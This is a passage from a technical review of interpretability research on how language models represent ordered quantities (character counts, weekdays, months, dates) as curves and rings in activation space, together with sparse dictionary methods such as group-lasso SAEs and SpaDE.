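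The curves at this stage bend only moderately and cover values from 1 to 15. Haiku can evidently compare two short ranges without strong curvature, so the ripples in the main curve probably serve mostly to keep 150 counts distinct.

Some of the counting heads also attend to the characters "@@", which mark a place in listings of code changes from which a line count might start. The researchers therefore inserted "@@" into the aluminum prompt without changing the length of the line. This drew the heads' attention away from the newline and disrupted the prediction. Most of the 180 character pairs the researchers tried had only a moderate effect. The most disruptive were mainly code symbols or delimiters, and many of them also drew the heads' attention.

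### Place cells and boundary cells

Gurnee and colleagues first noticed the character count through the latents of a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that covers several layers at once. Ten of its 10 million latents each respond to a range of counts. For example, one is active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65. For most counts, two or three are active together.

The researchers compare these latents to place cells, the neurons that together represent an animal's position. The latents' ranges also widen at higher counts, similar to how animals perceive number. Other latents respond to the number of characters remaining, much as boundary cells respond at particular distances from a wall.

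The comparison between the latents and place cells is imperfect because place cells are part of the brain, while the latents belong to a separate dictionary whose sparsity penalty encourages tiling. Haiku's boundary heads are a closer parallel because they are part of the model itself, and each responds most strongly at a different distance from the end of the line.

### Latents and geometry as two descriptions

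The ten latents and the curve describe the same representation. Adding up the active latents' atoms gives a path that follows the curve closely, with slight kinks near the atoms. The computation can be described as latents for the line width and the current count activating latents for the space remaining, or as an attention head twisting one curve to line up with another.

The researchers needed the latents to find the mechanism. They had first tried probing and patching without them and made little progress. They had not known that the count and the width were separate quantities, or that Haiku represents the width only at newlines. They learned both from the latents, although the latents were also hard to interpret. Dozens seemed vaguely related to newlines until the researchers tested them on text with known line widths.

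Latents break one operation into many interactions, a disadvantage that Gurnee and colleagues call a "complexity tax". An attention head that shifts the whole curve by a fixed offset looks like a long list of links between pairs of latents. The geometric description shows that the head applies a single shift and explains why this works at any line width.

But the geometric description requires researchers to know which quantity to plot. This is easy for character counts and much harder for predicting the next word, where Gurnee and colleagues relied on latents alone.

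The researchers also found that dictionaries of different sizes divided the character count into very similar ranges. A few latents covered the same range but responded differently depending on the line width. The researchers take the similarity between dictionaries as evidence against the pathological scaling that Michaud and colleagues describe, in which one manifold takes up ever more latents as the dictionary grows. However, this curve is one-dimensional, and such scaling is mainly a concern for surfaces of many dimensions.

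### The same curve in open models

Haiku's weights are not public, so other researchers have looked for the curve in open-weight models. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) examines several model families on text wrapped to 150 characters. The table compares how often each model predicted a newline where one belonged, how well a linear probe recovered the character count at the best layer, and how much of the variance in the average activations three components captured.

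| Model | Newlines predicted | Probe R² | Variance in three components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 77.9% | 0.87 | 93.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 62.5% | 0.85 | 95.3% |
| Pythia 410M | 63.8% | 0.72 | 97.4% |
| Pythia 160M | 36.1% | 0.74 | 95.4% |
| GPT-2 | 12.3–19.7% (all sizes) | 0.36 | 78.8% |

The stronger models place the counts in order along smooth curves that nearly fit in three dimensions, compared with six in Haiku. In Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, SAE latents with hill-shaped responses also cover the range of counts. GPT-2 does badly on every measure. The largest GPT-2 model predicts far fewer newlines than the smaller Pythia 410M, so size doesn't explain the poor results. T-Tech suspects differences in training data.

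The two Pythia models have similar probe scores but very different accuracy, so a count that a probe can read is not enough for good line breaks. The T-Tech experiments are correlational, so they show that the curve exists in these models but not that the models use it.

*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (Todd, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) adds causal evidence for Llama 3.1 8B. In layer 5, three components capture 96.8% of the variance of the average activations, and the counts form a helix. Removing these three dimensions greatly increased the line-breaking error at every width tested, while removing three random dimensions had little or no effect.

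They then trained a small add-on to the model to move its activations towards an ideal helix, without training it on the correct line breaks. The average error fell from 13.5 to 7.3 characters. Ordinary training on line breaks reduced the error further, to 4.6, but barely changed how well the activations fitted a helix.

Copying only the cleaner helix into the original model reduced the error from 13.5 to just 12.9. Todd and colleagues conclude that the training also had useful effects outside the helix. Llama needs the helix dimensions to break lines well, but noise in them accounts for little of its error.

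Twisting by attention heads also occurs in a larger model, Llama 3.1 70B. In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) asked the model to write sentences of a given number of words. Three heads in layer 18 responded more strongly as the end of the sentence approached.

The same heads are active when the model has to infer a length. The researchers gave it two random strings of equal length, followed by a third. When they replaced the activations at the ends of the first two strings with those from a prompt with shorter strings, the model predicted that the third would end sooner. In these heads, the target lengths and current positions lie on two aligned curves that show ringing, as in Haiku. For two of the three heads, each position most closely matches the target length of the same value.

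Dunefsky and colleagues also found the heads' signal near the ends of tweets, DNA sequences and table cells, although they selected these examples by hand. They did not intervene on the curves, so their evidence for the curves' shape comes from plots and similarities. The replication isn't fully independent, since two of the three authors also worked on the Haiku study.

### Four other ordered quantities

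The curve might be specific to counting characters, so Bassi and Tomar looked at four other ordered quantities in Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 4B (*Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, 2026): the nesting depth of brackets, the indentation of Python code, the position in a table, and the order of magnitude of a number.

| Quantity | Components needed for 90% of variance | Probe score on new data |
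|---|---|---|
| Bracket depth | 1 | 53–57% correct |
| Table column | 1 | 98–100% correct |
| Indentation | 2–3 (1 in some layers of Qwen3) | 94–95% correct |
| Table row | 1–4 | 75–82% correct |
| Order of magnitude | 4–5 | R² of 0.54–0.69 |

Bassi and Tomar report successful replications for bracket depth and table columns. In Gemma 2 2B, up to 15 of the 20 SAE latents that varied most with bracket depth were selective for particular depths. They suggest that a one-dimensional manifold forms when the current token determines the quantity. But the same closing bracket can appear at depth 2 or depth 7, so this explanation doesn't seem to fit bracket depth, one of their two main examples.

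The results also resemble Haiku's only loosely. If one component captures more than 90% of the variance, the averages lie close to a straight line, whereas Haiku's curve bends through six dimensions. For brackets in Gemma 2 2B, the average activations for depths 2 to 10 point in nearly the same direction and only depth 0 differs clearly, so the main component may largely separate "no brackets open" from everything else. The bracket probes were also at least 99% accurate on their training data, so they had overfitted badly.

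The clearest failure was order of magnitude, where the averages showed no clear order and the latents responded erratically. This is consistent with the number circles in other models, because averaging all numbers of the same length mixes numbers with different last digits, which would hide circles with periods of 2, 5 and 10.

Bassi and Tomar also measured twisting by how much each head's query weights change the distances between the average activations. For indentation, the highest score was 0.80 in Qwen3 and at most 0.33 in the Gemma models, and Qwen3's strongly twisting heads kept the levels roughly in order. For order of magnitude, Qwen3 scored almost as high, at 0.72, but its heads scrambled the order.

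This score can miss the operation found in Haiku. A pure rotation leaves all distances unchanged, so a head that rotated one curve to line up with another would score zero, and the low scores in Gemma don't rule out such heads. The high scores in Qwen3 also don't show that its heads compare two quantities.

Finally, Bassi and Tomar replaced each token's activation in the top three components with the activation of a token that had a different value. Probe accuracy fell sharply, by 67 percentage points for indentation in Gemma 2 9B, while doing the same along random directions had almost no effect. They acknowledge that this test locates the information the probes rely on but doesn't show whether the models use it to predict text.

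## Where the shapes come from and whether the points between examples mean anything

Experiments on a single task can show that a model depends on a ring or a curve, but they don't show why training puts the values in order or whether a point between two values represents anything.

### What superposition leaves unexplained

In 2024, one interpretability researcher framed the first question as a test of understanding. Suppose you give a colleague a full list of a model's features, describe when each one is active, and say that any set of nearly perpendicular directions will do. Your colleague can build an activation space in which the seven weekday features are active on all the right inputs, but the days will lack the order they have in the original model.

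The days of the week occur in similar texts, so some overlap between their vectors is expected, and a shared subspace alone would be less surprising. It is harder to explain why Monday overlaps more with Tuesday than with Thursday. Listing every overlap would reproduce the arrangement without explaining it, because the dot products between a set of vectors determine their whole arrangement, apart from rotations and reflections.

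In 2022, Elhage and colleagues noticed that correlated features in their toy networks sometimes merged into one, which reminded them of PCA. They had no general theory of how correlated features are arranged. Later researchers have looked for such a theory in the structure of concepts and in the statistics of text.

### What distances along a curve could mean

*The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) defines a feature as a set of values with a distance between any two of them. For the days of the week, the distance could be the number of days between them, counted the shorter way around the week. The paper assumes that each value has its own direction in activation space and that the direction changes continuously with the value.

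Their second assumption is that, for nearby values, the cosine similarity of the two directions depends only on the distance d between the values:

cosine similarity = g(d²), where g falls as d grows

The squared distance between two vectors of length 1 is 2 minus twice their cosine similarity. A value has a similarity of 1 to itself, so for a short step g(d²) is about 1 + g′(0)d². The step in activation space then has the length

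√(−2g′(0)) · d

A long path along the curve is made of short steps, so its length in activation space is proportional to the distance it travels through the concept's values, however much the curve bends. The straight-line distance between two activations is not proportional in this way, because the line cuts across the bends.

Modell and colleagues tested this on the years of the 20th century in GPT-2. The years lay along the curve in almost perfect order, but the distances between them didn't fit a scale of evenly spaced years. They fitted well, with a correlation of 0.99, when the researchers placed each year at log(2019 − year), where 2019 is the year GPT-2 was released. On this scale, the step from 1998 to 1999 is almost six times as long as the step from 1900 to 1901. Recent years probably get more space because the training text contains more about them. However, the researchers chose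 the logarithmic scale after the evenly spaced one had failed, so the high correlation is weaker evidence than if they had predicted it in advance.

They also found a correlation of 0.97 for the 365 dates of the year in one of OpenAI's text-embedding models, and a weaker fit for colours around the colour wheel. To get the fit for these embeddings, they had to project onto the first few principal components. The components they left out often had clear structure too, so distance in the model probably depends on more than position in the calendar or on the colour wheel.

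This theory explains what distances mean if its assumptions hold, but not why training would satisfy them. It also doesn't determine whether a feature is continuous. If a feature has seven values, the theory predicts seven points.

### From word counts to a circle

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derive the shapes from how often words appear near each other. They start with word embeddings, which learn only from such counts. In these models, the dot product of two words' vectors approximates

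log( P(i, j) / P(i)P(j) )

where P(i, j) is the probability that words i and j occur close together, and P(i) and P(j) are their separate frequencies. The value is high for words that occur together more often than chance would predict.

Karkada and colleagues found that this quantity depends mostly on how far apart two months are in the year, so it is roughly the same for January and February as for June and July. This symmetry is enough to produce a circle.

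To see why, write the similarity of days i and j as C(i − j), where C depends only on the distance around the week. Take a wave that goes through k full cycles per week, cos(wj) with w = 2πk/7. Now replace its value on each day i by a sum over all seven days, weighted by their similarity to day i:

Σⱼ C(i − j) cos(wj) = λ cos(wi), with λ = Σₘ C(m) cos(wm)

The result is the same wave multiplied by a number λ. The sine parts of the sum cancel because C is the same in both directions. A sine wave comes out multiplied by the same λ.

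A wave that keeps its shape in this way is a principal component of the days' vectors, and λ measures how much of the variation it carries. The cosine and the sine carry equal amounts, so they come as a pair and span a plane. In that plane, day i has the coordinates

√(2λ/7) · (cos wi, sin wi)

which is a point on a circle.

Suppose a day's similarity to itself is 1 and halves with each further day, to 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. Then λ is 1.29 for one cycle per week, 0.48 for two and 0.36 for three. The slowest pair, with one cycle per week, holds 61% of the variation between days, and a plot of it shows the seven days in calendar order. If every day were equally similar to all the others, the three values of λ would be equal, no plane would stand out and the days would have no order. The graded similarities therefore supply what the colleague's copy lacked.

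The faster pairs explain why these shapes look more complicated in three dimensions. Modell and colleagues found that the weekday and month rings in Mistral 7B, which look flat in the usual two-dimensional plots, weave up and down along a third component. Karkada and colleagues attribute the ripples in longer curves, such as the one for character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku, to faster waves.

Their theory also covers scales that don't wrap around, such as historical years. If similarity decays exponentially with distance, the components are still waves, but they no longer have to fit the scale a whole number of times. The first two components trace an open loop, which may be why the years of the 20th century looked like a ring in GPT-2 even though they don't repeat.

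### A ring without rotation

The derivation doesn't involve adding days or turning one day into another. The months form a circle even in a word-embedding model, which never answers questions about the calendar. A language model could learn the same circle from the same statistics, whether or not any later layer rotates it. Llama 3.1 8B seems to have learned the circle without rotating it to do calendar arithmetic, since *Arithmetic in the Wild* found a circle of months in the model but traced its calendar arithmetic to base-10 addition. A model could also use a circle learned this way, so a shape's origin doesn't determine how the model uses it.

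The circle doesn't depend on sentences that mention two months together. Karkada and colleagues took co-occurrence statistics from English Wikipedia, using a vocabulary of 25,000 words, and removed all co-occurrences between months. Embeddings with 1,000 dimensions still placed the months, excluding the ambiguous "May", in a circle in the right order.

This happens because many other words are seasonal. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the reverse. A handful of strongly seasonal words was enough to restore the order of the months, but the words "one" to "seventeen" were not. In the theory, the yearly wave gets stronger with the number of seasonal words, so removing the 144 entries for pairs of months hardly changes its strength.

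Karkada and colleagues proved these results for word embeddings. They also found that the predicted shapes agreed well with activations from language models, but they did not train a language model on altered text. Language models also adjust representations to the context, which the theory doesn't cover. For example, when a prompt makes clear that "May" is a month, the representations of the months become more circular from layer to layer.

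*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* reaches a similar result from the theory of superposition. Its small networks had to compress lists of which words appear in a piece of internet text. They arranged the words in clusters by meaning and in cycles. This effect was stronger when training included weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Overlap between two directions does little harm if the words they represent tend to appear together, because detecting "February" in a text about January is often correct.

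Each month in these lists is a separate on-or-off feature, while Karkada and colleagues' explanation of the removal test uses one continuous hidden variable, the time of year. Both produce a ring of months, so the ring can't show whether the stretch between January and February represents late January.

### Evidence for a continuous ring

Gupta and colleagues say that for a ring to be continuous, the model must produce activations between the known values on ordinary inputs, and those activations must affect its behaviour as intermediate values would.

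Engels and colleagues looked for the first kind of evidence in Mistral 7B. In their earlier plots, the days sat at the corners of a heptagon with nothing between neighbours. Their definition of a multi-dimensional feature doesn't require points between the days, but they thought such points would make the ring more convincing as a representation of time. They gave the model phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday" and projected the layer 30 activations onto the plane of the weekdays. The early phrases lay closer to the previous day and the late phrases closer to the next day. "Morning" and "evening" had the same effect.

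The result is suggestive, but it consists of plots of a few phrases. The plots don't show how far the points moved toward the next day compared with how far other changes of wording would move them, or whether the model uses their position to determine the time.

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, provide evidence about behaviour. They gave Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and averaged the layer-28 activations for each correct answer. They then fitted a smooth closed curve through the seven averages. They did the same for the model's outputs, treating each set of answer probabilities as a point and measuring the distance between two sets p and q as

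‖√p − √q‖ / √2

The outputs also formed a loop in calendar order, because the model puts most of the probability on one day and much of the rest on its neighbours. Distances along the two curves matched closely:

| Concept | Correlation along the curves | Correlation with straight lines between activations |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
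| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

Next, they replaced the activation with 50 successive points between one day and another. Along the curve from Monday to Thursday, probability shifted smoothly from Monday to Tuesday, then to Wednesday, then to Thursday. Along a straight line, it jumped between days that aren't neighbours, and near the middle unrelated words sometimes became more likely than any single day.

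These experiments make a good case for steering along the curve, but they are weaker evidence that the curve is continuous in the model. The fitted path to Thursday runs through the averages for Tuesday and Wednesday, so steering along it has to produce those days in order. The weekday correlation is calculated from 21 pairs of averages, and any two loops with seven evenly spaced points in the same order would give a correlation of 1.

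If later layers respond to similarity, the jumps along straight lines suggest that the days have largely separate directions, so they aren't evidence of a smooth ring either. The similarity between a day and the point halfway from Monday to Thursday is the average of that day's similarities to Monday and Thursday. On a perfectly flat ring, this average is 0.05 for Monday and Thursday and 0.20 for Tuesday and Wednesday, so the output there would be one of the days in between. With the halving similarities from the earlier example, the average is 0.56 for Monday and Thursday and 0.38 for the other two, so the output would jump from Monday to Thursday.

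### Seven spokes

Gupta and colleagues tested the same kind of curve much earlier in the network. They used neutral sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train", averaged the activations for each day and fitted a closed curve through the averages. They avoided arithmetic questions in the main tests because these push the model to name a day, which could by itself produce seven separate states. In the neutral sentences, the seven day names had a combined probability of 2% at the point where the researchers measured the effect, compared with 74% in the arithmetic questions.

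They then moved the activation at the weekday token around the curve in equal increments. When they did this at layer 2 of Llama 3.1 8B, the output hardly changed near each day and changed rapidly in between, like a staircase with seven steps. The contrast grew from layer to layer. Steering at layer 28 gave a much smoother response.

The researchers also measured sensitivity directly by calculating how much a tiny change at layer 2 alters the activation at layer 28. Earlier work had found that the activations a model normally produces tend to lie on plateaus, where small changes have little effect. Around the weekday ring, sensitivity had seven minima, one at each day. The regions of low sensitivity extended inward and outward from the ring, like the spokes of a wheel on a map of the plane.

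| Model | Sensitivity between days relative to sensitivity at the days, for changes along the ring | The same ratio for changes in all directions combined |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.71 | 1.12 |
| Mistral 7B | 6.68 | 1.30 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.34 | 1.01 |

The strong effect is thus specific to movement around the ring. If a model sorts each activation into one of seven days, it should be most sensitive to this movement, because crossing a border changes the day. For changes in all directions, the effect is modest in Llama and practically absent in GPT-2 XL. Gupta and colleagues add that researchers don't yet know what causes plateaus or how reliable low sensitivity is as a sign of the activations a model normally produces.

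### Checking the weekday words

The staircase could come from the vocabulary instead of the representation. Llama has a separate token for each day name and none for a point between Monday and Tuesday, so the scores of those tokens might change in steps even if everything else changed smoothly.

To check this, Gupta and colleagues excluded the 14 weekday tokens (each name with and without a leading space) from the output. The overall response became much weaker but kept its seven peaks. Random sets of other tokens showed the same pattern. The tokens whose scores followed the seven-peak pattern most closely were unrelated to weekdays, and their output vectors were no more similar to the day names' vectors than those of random tokens. The day names therefore strengthen the pattern but don't fully account for it.

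This control covers only the output. The averages that define the ring still come from prompts containing the seven names, and a smooth curve through seven points must pass through some region that no prompt produced. Higher sensitivity there could come from the choice of curve. As Gupta and colleagues point out, that would also be a reason to be cautious about fitted curves.

### Why the layer matters

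Near the end of the network, little computation remains between the activation and the output, so a gradual change in the activation gives a gradual change in the scores, whatever the activation represents. Even if each day had its own perpendicular direction, moving from one to the next at this stage would shift probability smoothly between two words. We should therefore expect smooth steering at layer 28 with or without a continuous ring.

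An early change passes through many more layers, which can strengthen some differences and suppress others. The staircase shows that these layers treat a point near Monday much like Monday itself. This is useful if small deviations are mostly noise.

The early and late interventions differed in target as well as layer. When Gupta and colleagues repeated the test with arithmetic questions, the early intervention changed the day named in the question, and the late one changed the answer at the end of the prompt. Steering the named day worked about 70% of the time up to layer 14 and not at all by layer 22, while steering the answer began to work only after layer 18. So the smooth ring and the stepped ring belong to different stages of the calculation. Steering the named day again produced a staircase, so the choice of prompt doesn't explain the steps.

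A staircase also doesn't rule out that the model stores something finer than the day. One later layer might round the position on the ring to the nearest day while another uses the exact angle for a different purpose. Gupta and colleagues therefore looked for quantities that the points between days could represent.

### Time of day

Points between two days on the ring would most naturally represent the time of day. If the ring represented the week continuously, each hour would take up about 2 degrees, and late evening would be more than 20 degrees past noon. Gupta and colleagues tested this in Llama with sentences such as "It was 9 pm on Monday", using 22 different hours. Early times shifted the activation towards the previous day and late times shifted it towards the next, as Engels and colleagues had seen in Mistral. But no shift exceeded 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to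 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size.

Llama represents the hour almost entirely outside the plane of the weekday ring. The main direction for the hour was at 88 degrees to that plane, and 99.8% of the variation between hours lay outside it. The first principal component of these activations mostly separated the hours, and the second and third separated the days.

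A small shift could still matter if later layers were sensitive to it, so the researchers tested whether it affects the model's predictions. They used prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and calculated the average hour Llama predicted next. Moving the activation halfway to a neighbouring day changed this average by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. For comparison, they took the direction that separates late from early and removed its component along the ring. Moving the activation the same distance along the resulting direction made the average 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later. Moving it in a random direction had almost no effect.

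This is the clearest evidence against reading the angle as time. It comes from Llama 3.1 8B, so it doesn't directly test the Mistral layer where Engels and colleagues found their shifts. Defending a continuous ring in Mistral would require a similar experiment there.

### Uncertainty between two days

A point between Monday and Tuesday might instead represent uncertainty about which day is right. Gupta and colleagues wrote 6,720 sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves" and recorded the activation at the full stop. The sentences ranged from "always" on one day and "never" on the other to "sometimes" on both.

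As sentences became more evenly balanced between two days, the activations moved along the first day's spoke towards the centre of the ring. For days two apart, their average distance from the centre fell from 0.56 to 0.43 of the ring's radius, while the angle to the nearest spoke hardly changed. Once a sentence favoured the second day, most activations lay along that day's spoke and moved outward again. The average for evenly balanced sentences would have been between the two spokes, although few individual activations were there.

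Length here behaves like strength in Olah's scaling condition, and direction identifies the day. The pattern held for five other ways of expressing uncertainty, including percentages and odds. It was clear for days two or three apart, but the spokes for neighbouring days are too close together for the clusters to separate cleanly. The test is therefore least informative about the gaps between neighbouring days, which a continuous ring would have to fill.

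### Weekdays in ordinary text

Constructed sentences may leave out the cases that normally fill the gaps between days. Gupta and colleagues therefore collected nearly 50,000 16-token excerpts, each ending in a day name, from FineWeb, a large set of web pages. In the weekday plane, the activations for any one day were widely scattered, typically by 0.65 of the ring's radius. Neighbouring days were only 0.90 of the radius apart, so many points fell between them.

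To find out what caused the scatter, they replaced the final day in each excerpt with each of the other six and subtracted the average of the seven activations from each. The scatter fell to 0.23, and seven distinct clusters appeared. The preceding text had mostly shifted the activations for all seven days in the same direction.

A rotation of the whole ring would still be visible after the subtraction. If an excerpt about a late evening moved every day 20 degrees forward, for example, the average of the seven days would stay at the centre. The researchers found no systematic rotation of this kind.

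All of these excerpts end in the name of a day, however. In the SAE cluster that Engels and colleagues found in Mistral, tokens for "weekend" lay between Saturday and Sunday. But a weekend includes both days rather than being a moment between them. The word presumably occurs in text with both, and on Karkada and colleagues' account that would be enough to put it between them.

### Whether seven states in a plane are one feature

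Gupta and colleagues claim only that the points between the days have no meaning of their own, not that the circular arrangement is spurious. If they are right, whether the weekdays still count as a multi-dimensional feature depends on how the term is defined.

The days of the week still count as a multi-dimensional feature under Modell and colleagues' definition, which allows a feature to be a set of seven values with cyclic distances. Under Engels and colleagues' definition, the answer depends on whether one follows the formula for the mixture condition, which counts any finite set of points as a mixture, or the verbal version, which does not. The causal evidence from Mistral and Llama 3 holds either way, because those models read the day from a position that takes two coordinates to specify.

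But the spokes can also be described as seven one-dimensional features that happen to share a plane, with the overlaps between their rays following from the statistics of text. The two descriptions differ on whether the model uses the order of the days. If some later layer relies on Tuesday being next to Monday, the seven rays form one structure, but if every layer only identifies the day, their order is a by-product of training.

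One could test whether the order of the days matters by giving them new positions in the plane and retraining only the parts of the model that read which day it is. If the model's errors on calendar questions then followed the new order, the order itself would matter. No experiment on the weekday ring has done this yet.

If the points between days have no meaning, an SAE with one latent per day loses no intermediate values, and steering to a point between Monday and Tuesday would not make the model represent the time as midnight.

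### Quantities with values in between

The weekday ring may be an unusually hard case for continuity because there are only seven days and each has a name. Gupta and colleagues leave quantities such as colour for later work and don't extend their conclusion to other shapes.

Belief states in small networks are clearly different, because the values between certainty about one state and certainty about another have an obvious meaning, and ordinary inputs produce many of them. The dates of the year are an intermediate case. In the text embeddings that Modell and colleagues studied, 365 dates fill a loop on which the names of the months alone would leave large gaps. This shows that the points between month names can have meaning, but not that a language model calculates with them.

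### Shapes that change with the question

Even one quantity in one model may not have a fixed shape. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, developed a way to compare possible shapes. For each one, a researcher specifies the distance dᵢⱼ that two examples should have. The method then finds the linear map W of the activations that minimises

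Σ ( ‖W(xᵢ − xⱼ)‖² − dᵢⱼ² )²

For dates on a circle, the distance between two dates is 2 sin(πδ), where δ is the fraction of a year between them, counted the shorter way. For clusters, the distance is 0 within a group and 1 between groups. The preferred shape is the one whose distances best fit new examples.

The researchers gave several models short texts about three people and their dates, followed by different questions. When the question was who came first, the models' representations of the correct person's date formed a circle at the end of the prompt. When the question was who was born in a particular season, clusters were the best fit in every Llama, Qwen and Gemma model they tested except one, which slightly favoured a variant of the circle. When the question was about warm or cold months, some models had clusters and others had an open curve.

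The circle fits poorly with Tiblias and colleagues' conclusion that models reshape a representation to suit the task. Deciding which of several dates comes first in a year requires a line with a beginning and an end, but a circle puts 31 December next to 1 January. A circle that the model learned from the statistics of text and kept regardless of the task would explain the result better.

Another possible explanation for the clusters is that the prompts contain different season words. A question about who was born in summer names the season of the right answer, which could make activations at the end of the prompt cluster by season. The fit was also far closer for the season clusters than for the circle of dates, with remaining errors of about 0.0009 and 0.08 in Llama 3.2 3B. A test with questions that don't name the season would show whether the ring of dates itself had changed.

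Tiblias and colleagues also added noise to the activations at the date, within the subspace their method had found. Noise in only two dimensions reduced the accuracy of Llama 3.2 3B, while the same noise in random subspaces of fewer than 100 dimensions had no detectable effect. The model's accuracy therefore depends on the information in that subspace, but the test can't show whether the dates form a ring, a line or clusters there.

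Several shapes often fitted almost equally well, and the researchers needed repeated resampling to choose among them. The method is also limited to the shapes that someone proposes. The researchers suggest that a model may represent the same quantity in several arrangements at once and use different ones for different questions, in which case no single shape would be correct.

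## Dictionary methods that give one feature several dimensions

Bhalla and colleagues see regrouping an SAE's latents after training as the best option only until methods exist that treat whole shapes as basic units. Several teams have built dictionaries that assign each feature a subspace, or at least make fewer assumptions about its shape.

### A penalty on groups of latents

The simplest repair is to put latents into groups, let them take negative values, and penalise each group as a whole. The values of the latents in group g form a short vector z_g, and their atoms are the columns of a matrix D_g. The loss is

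loss = ‖x − Σ D_g z_g‖² + λ Σ ‖z_g‖

The penalty adds up the lengths of the groups. A group's length is zero only if all its latents are zero, so the penalty tends to turn whole groups on or off.

Take a group of two latents whose atoms are perpendicular unit vectors in the plane of a circle. For the point at angle θ, the latents have the values cos θ and sin θ, and the length of the group is

√(cos² θ + sin² θ) = 1

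One group therefore reconstructs every point exactly with a penalty of 1. With ordinary atoms and an L1 penalty, the average penalty approaches 1 only as the number of atoms grows.

Splitting the circle between two groups does not lower the loss. If both contribute to a point x, their contributions a and b add up to x, and the triangle inequality gives ‖a‖ + ‖b‖ ≥ ‖x‖ = 1. A single group reaches the minimum loss by making its vector slightly shorter than x, while ordinary atoms can only approach that minimum.

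The group's length gives the strength of the feature and its angle gives the value, which fits Olah's scaling condition. An encoder can also apply its threshold to the length:

z → max(0, 1 − τ/‖z‖) z

With τ = 0.3, the vector (1.2, 0.5) shrinks from length 1.3 to length 1 and becomes (0.92, 0.38), with its angle unchanged. A threshold on the length has the same effect at every angle, unlike a threshold on a single latent.

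This idea is older than SAEs. Statisticians call the penalty the group lasso, and group-sparse coding uses it to learn atoms in groups. Hyvärinen and Hoyer (2000) applied a related method, independent subspace analysis, to small patches of natural images. It looks for subspaces where the lengths of a patch's projections are sparse and independent of each other, while the coordinates inside a subspace may depend on one another. Engels and colleagues' version of superposition similarly distinguishes features from the coordinates within them.

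Stripes in an image show why this is useful. A striped pattern shifted by φ can be written as

cos(ku − φ) = cos φ cos ku + sin φ sin ku

where u is the position in the image. Sliding the stripes sideways moves the point (cos φ, sin φ) around a circle without changing its length. Hyvärinen and Hoyer's subspaces behaved roughly like this. Their lengths depended on the orientation of an edge or stripe but much less on its exact position, like the responses of complex cells in the visual cortex.

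### The costs of grouping

Minimising this loss can't determine how large the groups should be. However an activation x is divided, the lengths of its parts add up to at least ‖x‖. A single group that spans the whole activation space reaches this minimum with no error but gives no information about the features. Researchers therefore have to fix the group size or penalise larger groups more.

The group lasso usually multiplies the length of a group of m latents by √m. For the circle, this raises the two-latent group's penalty to 1.41. Four ordinary atoms have a lower average penalty, 1.27, so the method would favor splitting the circle. Even if the factor were only 1.03, 11 evenly spaced atoms would have a lower average penalty than the group.

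A fixed group size suits only some features. Groups of two dimensions work for a flat ring, but the cone that Engels and colleagues describe needs three, and the character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku would take up three groups of two. If the groups are too large, the spare dimensions can represent something else.

Such mergers even lower the penalty when the features occur together. If two unrelated one-dimensional features are both active with value 1, the penalty is 2 when they are in separate groups and 1.41 when they share a group of two. If they never occur together, the penalty is the same either way, but merging them frees a group for another feature. Finding two features in one group is therefore no evidence that they form an irreducible feature. Researchers would still have to test the group's coordinates, for example with Engels and colleagues' separability and mixture indices.

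The individual latents in a group also have no meaning of their own, because rotating the atoms within their plane, and the latent values to match, changes neither the reconstruction nor the penalty. One training run might place Monday along the first axis, and another might place it halfway between the two axes. Only the plane and the arrangement of points in it can be compared across runs.

### The geometry each encoder assumes

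A group penalty changes the training loss. In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) focus instead on the encoder and ask which concepts a single latent can pick out. For a latent to respond to only one concept, the region of activation space where it is active must contain that concept's activations and exclude those of every other concept.

| SAE | Where a latent is active | What it assumes about concepts | Can the number of active latents vary? |
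|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU and JumpReLU | One side of a flat boundary | A flat boundary separates each concept from the rest | Yes |
| TopK | A set of pyramid-shaped regions | Concepts differ in angle and all have the same dimension | No |
| SpaDE | A patch around one point | Concepts differ in distance | Yes |

A flat boundary can separate each corner of the weekday heptagon from the others, but it can't separate a cluster at (1, 0) from clusters at (0, 0) and (3, 0), which lie on either side of it. Such cases arise when a vector's length carries information, as in the onion code that Csordás and colleagues found in recurrent networks.

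Hindupur and colleagues designed SpaDE, short for Sparsemax Distance Encoder, to drop the assumptions of flat boundaries and equal dimensions. Each latent has a prototype, which is a point in activation space. The encoder measures the squared distance dᵢ from the activation to every prototype and computes

zᵢ = max(0, −c dᵢ − t)

The number c is a scale factor, and the encoder chooses t for each input so that all latent values add up to 1. Nearby prototypes get positive values and distant ones get zero. A decoder then adds up the atoms in the usual way.

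With eight prototypes evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1 and c = 2, a point on a prototype activates only that prototype's latent, with value 1. A point halfway between two neighboring prototypes activates each of their latents with value 0.5. If the atoms equal the prototypes, the reconstructions form an octagon inside the circle.

SpaDE therefore tiles a circle, so one feature still corresponds to many latents. Hindupur and colleagues, in their summary *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* (2025), attribute its advantage mainly to how well it tiles concept manifolds. Tiling helps if each latent should respond to one concept or part of a concept, but researchers still have to find out which latents belong to the same shape.

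### How SpaDE performed

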